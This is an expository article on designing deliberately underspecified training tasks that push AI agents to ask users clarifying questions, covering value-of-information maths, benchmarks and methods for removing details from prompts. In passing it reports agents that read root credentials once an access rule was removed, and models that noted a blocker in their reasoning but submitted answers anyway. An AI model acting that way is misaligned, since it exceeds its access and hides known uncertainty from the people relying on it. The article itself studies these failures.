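# Deliberately Underspecified Training Tasks That Make Asking the User Necessary

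## What is a deliberately underspecified task?

A deliberately underspecified task is a training exercise in which the builder withholds information an AI agent needs and gives it to a user the agent can ask. The agent is a language model that uses software tools to search files, run programs and send email. Current agents often guess when information is missing, and these tasks are meant to teach them to ask a clarifying question instead, meaning one that obtains the information the task needs. Agents encounter these tasks during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

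*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes "Send the report to the team" among its examples of prompts with missing information. A builder could place this request in a simulated office with a file store, an email program and a staff directory. The agent searches the file store and finds one recent report. It then opens the directory and learns that the user belongs to the legal, finance, sales and operations teams. No file or old message shows which team should get the report. The agent asks, the user replies that it is for legal, and the agent sends the email. A checking program then compares the recipients with the answer the builder stored and gives a reward of 1. An agent that picked a team at random would have earned 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

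The simulated user is also a program, usually a second language model. It has the withheld information, and a disclosure rule determines which facts it may reveal in answer to which questions. People could not do this job at the scale training needs. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 256 conversations per update for up to 300 updates, or up to 76,800 conversations in one training run.

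Checking in with the user matters for safety because an agent's hasty action may be irreversible. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this risk for agents that operate tools in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022) argue in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* that a question also gives a person a natural moment to step in and shows where the agent's knowledge stops.

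### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. A language model's policy is encoded in its weights, and its actions are pieces of text, such as a tool call or a question. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the interaction loop in code. The model writes an action, and the environment carries it out and returns a new state, a reward and a flag for whether the attempt is over. A rollout is one complete attempt, including any questions and answers. In the simplest version, used in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), a rollout earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training raises the average reward.

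That objective doesn't reward questions directly, so training makes them more common only where they raise the success rate. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs several rollouts from the same prompt and scores each against the others. Suppose that in eight rollouts of the report task, four ask and succeed, and four guess a team, one of which correctly guesses legal. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. After subtracting that average, each rollout that asked scores +0.375 and each wrong guess scores −0.625, so the update makes asking more likely and guessing less likely overall. But the lucky guess also scores +0.375, because the reward depends only on the outcome. A task on which guesses are usually right will therefore teach the agent to guess.

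### The user's intent as a hidden state

Researchers usually describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent has to act on its history, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines as the record of what the agent has observed and done. In the report task, the agent can open every file and read the whole directory, but it cannot see one part of the state, the user's intent. This intent is conventionally written θ and here has the value "legal".

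*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) starts one step earlier, with a cooperative game. A user and an agent share a single reward, but only the user knows θ. The reward is the value of the final result under θ, minus the user's burden from reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions. Fixing how the user behaves, as a builder does by writing a simulated user, turns the game into a POMDP for the agent alone. The best policy for that POMDP is the best policy for the simulated user, and it suits real people only to the extent that they answer in a similar way.

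The agent's uncertainty is a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible intent. After each reply it changes by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(reply | θ)

Before the agent asks its question, each of the four teams has probability 0.25. The user is almost certain to reply "legal" if they mean the legal team and very unlikely to otherwise, so that reply moves nearly all the probability to legal. The formula describes how an ideal agent would revise its view and gives a standard for judging a real one. A trained language model need not store these probabilities in a table.

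Deng and colleagues trained a separate question-asking model to assist an agent at a simulated retail service desk. The shopper's true goal, or hidden intent, is not shown to the agent. It guides the simulated shopper's replies and is the reference for scoring each question. In their example, a tool call fails because the agent lacks a detail, the question-asking model asks for it, and the corrected call succeeds.

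### What can be missing, and who knows it

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks around what they call blockers. A blocker is one item that prevents correct completion until someone resolves it. Theirs come in three kinds:

- Missing information (42% of the 1,131 blockers): a required value appears nowhere. A database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" and gives no time limit for "quick".
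- Ambiguous requests (36%): several readings are valid and lead to different results. "Countries in the Middle East" covers a different list for different users.
- Contradictory information (22%): two instructions cannot both hold. A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

Missing and ambiguous information are hard to tell apart. "The team" can be described as missing a name or as having four possible readings. Pu and colleagues do distinguish the two, and use "underspecification" only for missing information. The wider sense is more useful for training because, in all three kinds, the prompt and the environment together do not determine what counts as the correct result.

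That definition includes the environment because many facts missing from a prompt are in files the agent can search. An agent that asks where the report is, when a search would find it, wastes the user's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore accept a blocker only if its resolution appears nowhere the agent can look, including the code, tests, database and documentation. They also require that nobody could reasonably guess it. An exact timeout in milliseconds qualifies, but three retries or port 8080 does not, because an experienced developer would try those first. These two requirements leave only knowledge that the user alone has, such as a preference or a decision nobody wrote down.

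The gap may also become apparent only after some work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an off-the-shelf model, the database tasks without the tools to inspect the databases, its questions resolved 11% of the blockers. With the tools, they resolved 61%.

Underspecification is different from difficulty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses the request "find me a shirt". An agent may be unsure because the shop stocks many similar shirts, in which case it should choose carefully, or because the user never gave a size or colour, in which case it should ask. Matsnev's prompting-only method has the model output a separate number for each kind of uncertainty, and only the second can trigger a question.

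A vague prompt doesn't always require clarification. Pu and colleagues sort their shortened prompts by what happens when off-the-shelf agents attempt them without help. A prompt is outcome-critical if every attempt fails because the deleted detail is missing, which makes asking necessary. It is divergent if some attempts succeed and others reach different outcomes, and benign if the agents reliably fill the gap on their own. Deletion can also produce a different task with nothing missing. Removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. An agent that carries it out without asking has done nothing wrong, and marking this as a failure trains the agent to ask unnecessary questions.

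### When asking pays

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The agent's best guess is right with probability p, which measures the guessability of the withheld information. A question costs c, and suppose the answer guarantees success. Guessing is then worth p on average and asking is worth 1 − c. Asking wins when 1 − c > p, that is, when

c < 1 − p

The right-hand side is the chance that the guess is wrong, so the agent should ask when c is smaller than that chance. With four equally likely teams and c = 0.1, guessing is worth 0.25 and asking is worth 0.9. If nineteen of the user's last twenty reports went to legal, so that p = 0.95, guessing is worth 0.95 and asking is still worth 0.9, so the agent should send the email without asking.

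A builder controls both how easily the agent can guess a withheld fact and how much a question reduces the reward. If a guess is 95% likely to be right and a question reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent learns not to ask, which is the correct behavior. Because asking is sometimes a mistake, results need two numbers. The ask rate is the share of rollouts on incomplete tasks in which the agent asks at least one question. The false-ask rate is the same share on complete tasks, where a question reduces the reward and has no benefit.

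In practice, the rule needs adjusting because the agent may fail even when it has the right answer. If it then succeeds with probability s, guessing is worth sp and asking is worth s − c, so asking is better when c < s(1 − p). Stakes also matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf models and made a correct guess at an animal worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis worth 10. At the higher stake, a 5% chance of error lowers the expected reward by 0.5, so a question with a penalty of 0.1 is worth asking even when p = 0.95.

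Asking is less valuable when the user can correct a wrong action. If a correction lowers the payoff by k, guessing is worth 1 − (1 − p)k, and asking is better only when c < (1 − p)k. When a correction is no more trouble than a question, the agent should try something. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found this in a question-answering test, also with off-the-shelf models. Once users could easily correct a first answer, their method often estimated that asking a question beforehand added nothing. This doesn't apply to an email sent to the wrong team, because nobody can unsend it.

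The general rule covers any number of intents, actions and answers. Dong and colleagues write U(θ, a) for the worth of action a when the intent is θ. The value of acting now, on belief b, is the expected worth of the best available action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a)

For a question q, the agent considers each possible answer y, works out the belief b_y it would then hold, and takes the value of the best action under that belief. It weights these values by how likely each answer is and subtracts the value of acting now:

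VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

This is the value of information. The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c if that is above zero, and otherwise acts. "Which team?" has a value of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, or 0.65 after subtracting c. A yes or no to "Is it legal or finance?" leaves two candidates either way, so that question has a value of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, or 0.15 after subtracting c. "Do you like the report's new cover?" has no value, even if the reply is informative, because no answer changes where the email should go.

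Pranav and colleagues note that some questions are useful only because their answers make a better second question possible. The formula undervalues these questions because it covers only one question ahead.

### From interface design to training

Dong and colleagues credit this calculation to the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Horvitz applied it to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He advised designers to allow for uncertainty about a user's goals, weigh the expected benefits and harms of acting, resolve key uncertainties through dialogue without bothering people needlessly, and limit the harm from poor guesses. His test case, LookOut, read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and used two thresholds to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar.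 Suppose the right choice between acting and staying quiet is worth 1, the wrong choice 0, and a question 0.9 in either case. The program should then stay quiet below a probability of 0.1, act above 0.9, and ask in between. The upper threshold comes from the same rule, c < 1 − p, with c = 0.1.

LookOut had only one question to ask, but Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied how to choose among many. They collected about 77,000 posts from StackExchange help forums, each with a clarifying question and its answer, and trained a neural network to rank ten candidate questions for a post by the expected usefulness of the answers. For a user who cannot configure a system, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is more useful than a question about the make of the wifi card. On 500 posts rated by experts, the network's top choice was a question that at least one of two experts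 had called best 27.7% of the time, a modest gain over the 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value calculation. Chance was 17.5%. Their formula also did not subtract V(b). This doesn't affect the ranking, since V(b) is the same for every question about one post, but it means the score can't be used to decide whether to ask at all. Rao and Daumé suggested using reinforcement learning to extend the method to longer conversations.

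Nguyen and colleagues took that approach in 2022 with an agent that searched simulated houses for objects. They used reinforcement learning to teach it when to ask a simulated human to describe its surroundings, its goal or an easier subgoal. About a quarter of its actions were requests for help, and in unfamiliar conditions it succeeded two to seven times as often as an agent that worked alone.

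Researchers have taken two approaches with language models. Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. do no training. Before each decision, they have an existing model list possible intents, simulate the answers to each candidate question, and compute the question's value. On a household planning test, Nguyen-Hien et al.'s method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it used about a fifth as many questions. However, it needs a round of simulated conversations before every decision. The other approach moves that effort into training, so that the finished agent can produce a good question directly.

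The two approaches aim at nearly the same quantity. When the values of all the questions in a rollout are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value of the final result minus the value of what the agent could have achieved from the request alone. The second term is fixed by the task. Pranav and colleagues use this to argue that rewarding the final result, without explicitly calculating the value of questions, trains an agent to maximise their total value, provided it makes good use of the answers. Their agent was an 8-billion-parameter model that asked about details missing from image requests. When a simulated user answered one question per missing detail, the agent recovered 27.7% of the withheld details before training and 78.2% after. With questions switched off, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after.

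## Why do agents guess when information is missing?

An agent may guess because it hasn't noticed that information is missing, or it may notice and guess anyway. The result looks the same, but the remedies differ. An agent that misses gaps has to learn to recognise them, while one that already does has to learn that asking is worthwhile. Tests of models as their developers released them have found both failures.

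### How often off-the-shelf agents ask

HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, shows the steepest drop in performance. Trinh and colleagues gave four models its database and software tasks with all the information in the prompt, and again with three to five blockers per task and a tool for asking a simulated user. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the table, "blockers resolved" is the share of blockers the model's questions cleared up.

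| Model | Databases: full information | Databases: must ask | Databases: blockers resolved | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

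Some of these agents are better at asking than their pass rates suggest, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved about 61% of the database blockers. If it resolved each one independently with that probability, it would clear all four blockers of a task in 0.61⁴, or 14%, of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% in the table. The GPT models have a more basic problem, since their questions resolved less than a quarter of the database blockers.

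No model resolved more than 37% of the software blockers. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned so much general engineering practice that they have a plausible default for most unstated details. Database questions depend more on the particular business, so missing information is a little easier to recognise in them.

Pu and colleagues found a much wider spread in how often models asked questions in February 2026. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts at incomplete tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked none in software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on the tool-use tasks and 11% on software repair. Not asking was sometimes reasonable, because 35 of the 100 software prompts had only benign gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the software tasks without a user and did no better with one. But GPT-5.2, which asked in 81%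 of software attempts, raised its pass rate from 69% to 91% when it had a user, so the models that asked less probably missed questions that would have helped. GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions, which a language-model judge found in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything.

The ask rate also depends on how the prompt describes the user. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tool-use tasks with different user descriptions. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the user was described as waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. The same details were missing in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's willingness to ask. The model still asked more when the missing detail was more important. Its rate ranged from 0.99 questions per attempt, when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, to 0.22, when the gap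 was benign and the user was the executive.

The harness, the program that assembles what a model reads and carries out its tool calls, also has a large effect on whether the model asks. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five off-the-shelf models in each of four harnesses, with 20,160 runs on 48 tasks and their incomplete versions. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro in versions from July and August 2026. Across the four harnesses, they asked for information in 6.8% to 18.2% of runs on incomplete tasks, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Its weights were the same in both, so the low rate in OpenClaw doesn't mean that it cannot recognise a gap. However, a harness can make gaps harder to see by changing what the model reads. Nobody replied to the requests, so the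 study measures whether agents ask, not how well they use an answer.

A simple hint can make models ask more. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions with 463 planted ambiguities. They scored eleven off-the-shelf models by F1, which is high only if a model asks about most of the ambiguities and rarely asks needlessly. Scores ranged from 16.0% for Qwen3.6-Max to 64.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt warned of possible ambiguity and encouraged questions, the average over ten models rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, and Qwen3.6-Max reached 51.8%. The hint didn't change the models' weights, so they could already find many of these ambiguities, but without it they either didn't look or didn't ask. Final accuracy rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%, because a model has to resolve several ambiguities in a row to get the final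 answer right.

### Gaps that agents miss

A wrong guess is hard to notice when the later steps still work. One DiscoBench question refers to an award-winning game by Pathea Games, but two of the studio's games have won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. An agent that picks the wrong one still finds a real publisher at the next step, and every later search returns valid facts about the wrong subject. Another question mentions the "Land of Hajimi", a made-up nickname for a country. A search for that name finds nothing, which alerts the agent to the problem. Tao and colleagues found that models generally detected such factual errors more often than they detected descriptions that fit several things.

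Vague wording also leads agents to guess. When Pu and colleagues tested ways of removing information from tasks, Gemini 3 Flash often made confident wrong assumptions about phrases such as "the file", while deleting the detail altogether could make it obvious that something was missing. Huang and colleagues found the same difference with task goals. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and in 13.2% when it was ambiguous.

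Missing restrictions are the hardest to notice. When Huang and colleagues removed the rules on what the agent could access or change, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. They finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but none of the finished runs followed the original rules. When asked to create a storage bucket, one agent read the root credentials in all three runs without the rule and in none of the runs with it. The agent had no sign that a rule had ever existed, so it is somewhat harsh to call this a failure to notice, but credentials are sensitive enough that a careful person would ask before opening them.

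The GPT models in HiL-Bench mostly seem to have failed to detect that information was missing. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. In 73–93% of the GPT models' tool-use failures on the databases, they called the right tool with the wrong values, and 76–88% of their reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs. Adding a tool for asking questions barely changed the pattern.

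### Gaps that agents notice and ignore

Claude Opus 4.6 failed differently. The judge sorted its failures into three categories, and in 45% of those classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills.

Tao and colleagues suggest that search agents often do the same. They compared nine models on 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached. Agents that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed after at most three searches got past it 56.5% of the time, and those that searched more than three times and never asked, 51.9%. Tao and colleagues infer that the repeated searchers had seen several candidates and were uncertain, but failed to ask. That is plausible, but a long search can also mean that the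 step was hard or the search engine unhelpful. The agents also chose for themselves when to ask, so asking may not account for the full gap of roughly 40 points.

Su and Cardie (2026) tested directly whether models recognize ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, they gave ten off-the-shelf models 1,000 trivia questions, including 575 ambiguous ones such as "Who was the president?", where the answer depends on the year. In one condition the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they answered it. GPT-4.1 judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but when answering, it asked for clarification on 0.3%. For GPT-4o the figures were 80.3% and 0.5%. No model asked about more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages generally made them ask less often.

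However, the study doesn't establish that models usually recognise when they should ask. GPT-4o also labelled 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 labelled 52% of them ambiguous. A model that labels every question ambiguous will be right about all the ambiguous ones, even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones. Averaging each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions removes this advantage, and the ten models then score between 51% and 62%, where chance is 50%. The study does establish that models seldom ask unprompted, although they were prompted to answer the question directly, which discourages asking, and most of them were old by 2026.

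In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both failures on the same attempts. They gave two open models questions with an essential fact missing, many of them mathematical. A language-model judge checked whether each model's reasoning recognised that the fact was missing and whether its final answer abstained, meaning it declined to commit to an answer. Human annotators checked 200 abstaining responses and found that every response had recognised the missing fact. Subtracting the abstention rate from the detection rate therefore gives the share of cases in which a model noticed that the fact was missing and answered anyway.

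| Model and method | Missed the gap | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, off the shelf | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| with a prompt to check for missing information | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| after plain reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| after Judge-Then-Solve training | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, off the shelf | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
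| with a prompt to check for missing information | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| after plain reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| after Judge-Then-Solve training | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% |

Before training, both failures were common. Qwen3 gave an unsupported answer to 78.9% of the questions, and in about 40% of those cases its reasoning had already identified the problem. Reinforcement learning reduced both failures. (The 5.8% for Qwen3 after plain reinforcement learning comes from the main results. A different detection figure elsewhere in the paper would make it 14.2%.)

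In Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model must first write down whether the question is answerable and stop there if it decides that it isn't. This practically eliminated cases where the model noticed that information was missing but answered anyway. However, accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3, partly because the models now declined some questions they could have answered.

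These numbers are limited evidence about agents for two reasons. First, abstaining is easier than asking, because a model that abstains doesn't have to work out what to ask or use the reply. Second, the judge could only count a gap as noticed if the model wrote about it. Both the prompt and the Judge-Then-Solve format instruct the model to write about missing information, so some of the rise in detection may come from the model reporting gaps it would otherwise have noticed but not mentioned.

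### Looking for ambiguity inside the model

Researchers can get around the limits of written reasoning by examining a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text at each layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fit w and b on questions labelled ambiguous or clear, without changing the language model, then test the probe on new questions.

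In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether ambiguity could be detected from the hidden states of three off-the-shelf models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma). They averaged the hidden states at the fourteenth layer over the whole question, before the model had written anything. Probes fitted on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions classified new ones with 91–97% accuracy. Much of the signal lay in a few neurons (single positions in the hidden-state vector), and sometimes in just one.

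The probes did far better than Su and Cardie's models, which scored 51–62% when asked directly, although one of the two datasets used for the probes was also the one Su and Cardie used. One explanation is that models compute whether a question is ambiguous but can't report it well. Another is that the probes respond to something simpler. Clear questions tend to be longer and to include a date, a place or a full name. A probe that detects dates would do well on such questions without measuring whether the model had recognised an ambiguity.

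Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first is to train a classifier on only the question's words and length. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing. The second is to test the probe on clear and ambiguous questions with equal amounts of detail. Agents are harder to probe because what is missing may depend on how a request relates to a file the agent opened twenty steps later. A probe that works on single trivia questions may not detect that.

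Even a probe that passed these tests would only show that the information is present in the hidden state. It wouldn't show that the model uses it. To test for use, Zhang and colleagues changed the hidden state directly, a technique called activation steering:

new h = h + αv

The vector v is a direction in the hidden state, and α sets how far to push along it. On 500 ambiguous questions that the models had originally answered, pushing only the few selected neurons shifted responses towards abstention, so these neurons can influence whether a model answers. But Zhang and colleagues derived v by comparing ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions it had answered. The direction could therefore represent reluctance to answer as much as ambiguity. Applying the same push to clear questions would help distinguish the two, since a general reluctance would make the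 model decline those as well.

### How ordinary training rewards guessing

Standard training gives a model little reason to ask, even when it notices that information is missing. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming uses complete tasks with checkable answers and no user to reply, so asking a question only wastes a turn. If an incomplete task slips into the training set, a model that asks gets no reply, produces no answer and scores 0. A model that guesses scores p on average, where p is the chance that the guess is right. Guessing therefore scores higher whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 5%.

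This reward doesn't penalize the model for noting in its reasoning that a detail is missing, as long as it then answers. It would therefore produce the pattern Gu and colleagues found, in which a model identifies the gap and answers anyway. It also doesn't reward the model for getting better at finding gaps, which would help explain why it misses some.

Public benchmarks have the same flaw. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard programming tests give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent confirmed with the user, so developers who optimise for these tests never see the difference. Su and Cardie similarly argue that models trained on human ratings learn not to express doubt if raters prefer direct answers.

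None of these studies examined how the commercial models were trained, so the link between training and those models' behaviour is an inference. It is supported by Gu and colleagues' experiment, in which rewarding abstention made a model abstain more. In their plain reinforcement learning, abstaining on an incomplete question earned 1 and answering it earned 0. On complete questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Qwen3's abstention rate on incomplete questions rose from 21.1% to 63.6% in 400 training steps. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which intensive fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining.

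### What training has to supply

Most agents need to get better both at noticing missing information and at asking about it once they notice, but the balance varies by model. Prompting a model to look for missing information is a rough test of which it needs more. If the model starts asking, it could already recognise the gap and mainly needs a reason to ask. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 missed 27.2% of gaps with such a prompt and 27.1% after full training, so training improved what it did about the gaps it found, but not how many it found. DeepSeek missed 43.5% with the prompt and only 11.3% after training, so training appears to have improved its detection as well.

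Whether an agent guesses also depends on what kind of information is missing. Off-the-shelf agents notice a missing goal fairly often, so rewarding the right result may be enough to make them ask about it. They rarely notice an unstated restriction or a detail with an obvious default, so the training set needs tasks in which proceeding without asking about these leads to failure.

An agent that never asks is especially hard to train, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If the agent guesses wrongly in all eight rollouts of a GRPO group, they all score 0 and it learns nothing. If it asks in 5% of rollouts, the chance that at least one of the eight includes a question is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. At 50%, the chance is over 99%. In Judge-Then-Solve, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,091 worked examples before reinforcement learning, so that it already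 produced the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning on examples of good questions could likewise get an agent that never asks to start asking.

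## How is information removed from a complete task?

Builders usually make an underspecified task by removing part of a complete task's prompt. The complete task already has a correct answer and a grader, such as a set of software tests, and the builders know which fact they removed. The simulated user can therefore answer questions about that fact, and the same grader can score the result.

Naturally vague requests don't have these advantages. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened clear GitHub issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people file for shared software. They didn't use issues that were already vague because nobody had recorded what a complete version would say. If an agent did better after asking about one of those, they couldn't tell whether the missing information was the reason.

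An agent that can't do the complete task will fail whether it asks or not, so the shortened version can't teach it to ask. For *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues therefore chose tasks that models could already do. From the 731 software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, they kept the 417 with at least three tests that fail before a correct fix and pass after it. Of those, they kept the 100 that each of three models had solved at least once in three attempts. Models had fully completed only 7 of 33 simulated office tasks, so the researchers relaxed the standard there and accepted 13 on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checks on average. In a summary of the project, they write that the method should work on any task that a program can run and score.

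### Choosing what to remove

In LHAW, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) reads the complete prompt and lists its segments, the small pieces of information whose removal could change the outcome. It puts each segment in one of four categories, which Pu and colleagues derived from agents' failures on the 33 office tasks:

- Goal: what to produce, such as a file name, a format or the columns of a table.
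- Constraint: how to do it, such as a date range, a spending limit or a rounding rule.
- Input: where the data comes from, such as a file, a web address or an order number.
- Context: background knowledge, such as what an abbreviation means or how the company calculates overtime.

The model then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse, and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 0 if the agent can't recover the value without being told, 0.5 if it could find the value by looking around, and 1 if the value is an obvious default or appears elsewhere in the prompt. Together they give the segment's priority for removal:

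priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

One office task asks for a payroll spreadsheet based on a file called april-attendance-data.csv. Using the wrong file would ruin the payroll, so criticality is 1. The agent could list the folder's contents and find the file, so guessability is 0.5, and the priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The name of the new spreadsheet would have a priority of 1, because the agent can't look up the name of a file that doesn't exist yet.

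The priority would be the expected loss from guessing, and so the most a question could be worth, if guessability were the probability of a correct guess and criticality were the loss from a wrong one. But the 0.5 for the attendance file isn't really a probability. An agent can find the file by listing a folder, so it should look for it, and under Trinh and colleagues' rules for HiL-Bench, the file name wouldn't count as a blocker. For training, a builder would do better to start with segments whose guessability is 0.

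These scores are only a language model's estimates. To improve them, Pu and colleagues can also give the model a record of a successful attempt and a list of the grader's checks. The model then identifies whether the attempt used each segment, how early it did so, and which checks depend on that segment. In the payroll example, the attempt first used the attendance file 15% of the way through, and two checks depended on it.

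### Deleting a detail or making it vague

A model then rewrites the prompt without the chosen segments, in one of three ways. It can delete them, replace them with vague language ("vaguify") or replace them with a generic phrase ("genericize"). One of the office tasks asks the agent to make a formatted copy of a spreadsheet, with sky-blue header cells (colour code #87CEEB) and every value horizontally centred. Pu and colleagues removed the colour and the alignment:

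| Version | Header colour | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sky blue (#87CEEB) | horizontally centred |
| Delete | "Change the background color of top-header cells" | "Make sure all cell values are in their cells" |
| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

Scored by hand with the same rubric, the colour has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, assuming the wrong shade fails the task and no file gives the right one. Centring is a common choice that an agent might make anyway, so a guessability of 0.5 seems fair, which gives a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If the grader gave partial credit, both criticality scores would drop to 0.5 and the priorities would halve to 0.5 and 0.25. A builder therefore has to know how the task will be graded before deciding what to remove.

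None of the three versions is quite right. The vague one barely removes the alignment, since most people would take "centered" to mean horizontally centered. The generic one arguably lets the agent choose, because someone who asks for "an appropriate color" may be happy with any sensible one. Deletion leaves an instruction to keep the values in their cells, which is meaningless.

Pu and colleagues compared the three operations on office tasks, using off-the-shelf Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. They classed a version as outcome-critical if every attempt failed for lack of the missing detail. This was true of 146 of 233 versions with the detail deleted, 151 of 233 with it made generic and 173 of 229 with it made vague. The dataset they released uses only deletion.

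An agent can also infer a deleted detail from the rest of the prompt. In another version of the payroll task, the model deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The expected question was what to calculate from the attendance and salary data. But the prompt still specified a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so a sensible agent wouldn't need to ask.

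### Rewriting software issues

Ambig-SWE removes information more simply, without segments or scores. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues started with the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, which human annotators had judged clear enough to solve. They had GPT-4o summarise each issue so that a reader would understand the general problem but a coding agent couldn't fix it. For example, one summary says that a method fails on byte input in Python 3 but leaves out its name, `Header.fromstring`, which an agent learns if it asks.

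On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the original issue and 8.5% of its named entities, and half kept 3% of the entities or less. They had fewer code snippets, error messages, links and half-finished sentences than issues that people had left vague. Some real issues are just as bare, though. One contains little more than a request for ASCII printing of singularity functions.

GPT-4o decided what to leave out of the summary, so the builder doesn't know in advance which facts are missing. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues had a language model compare the summary with the complete version afterwards and list the differences. The complete version also came with comments from the project's developers, which the summary never included, so not all the differences come from summarising.

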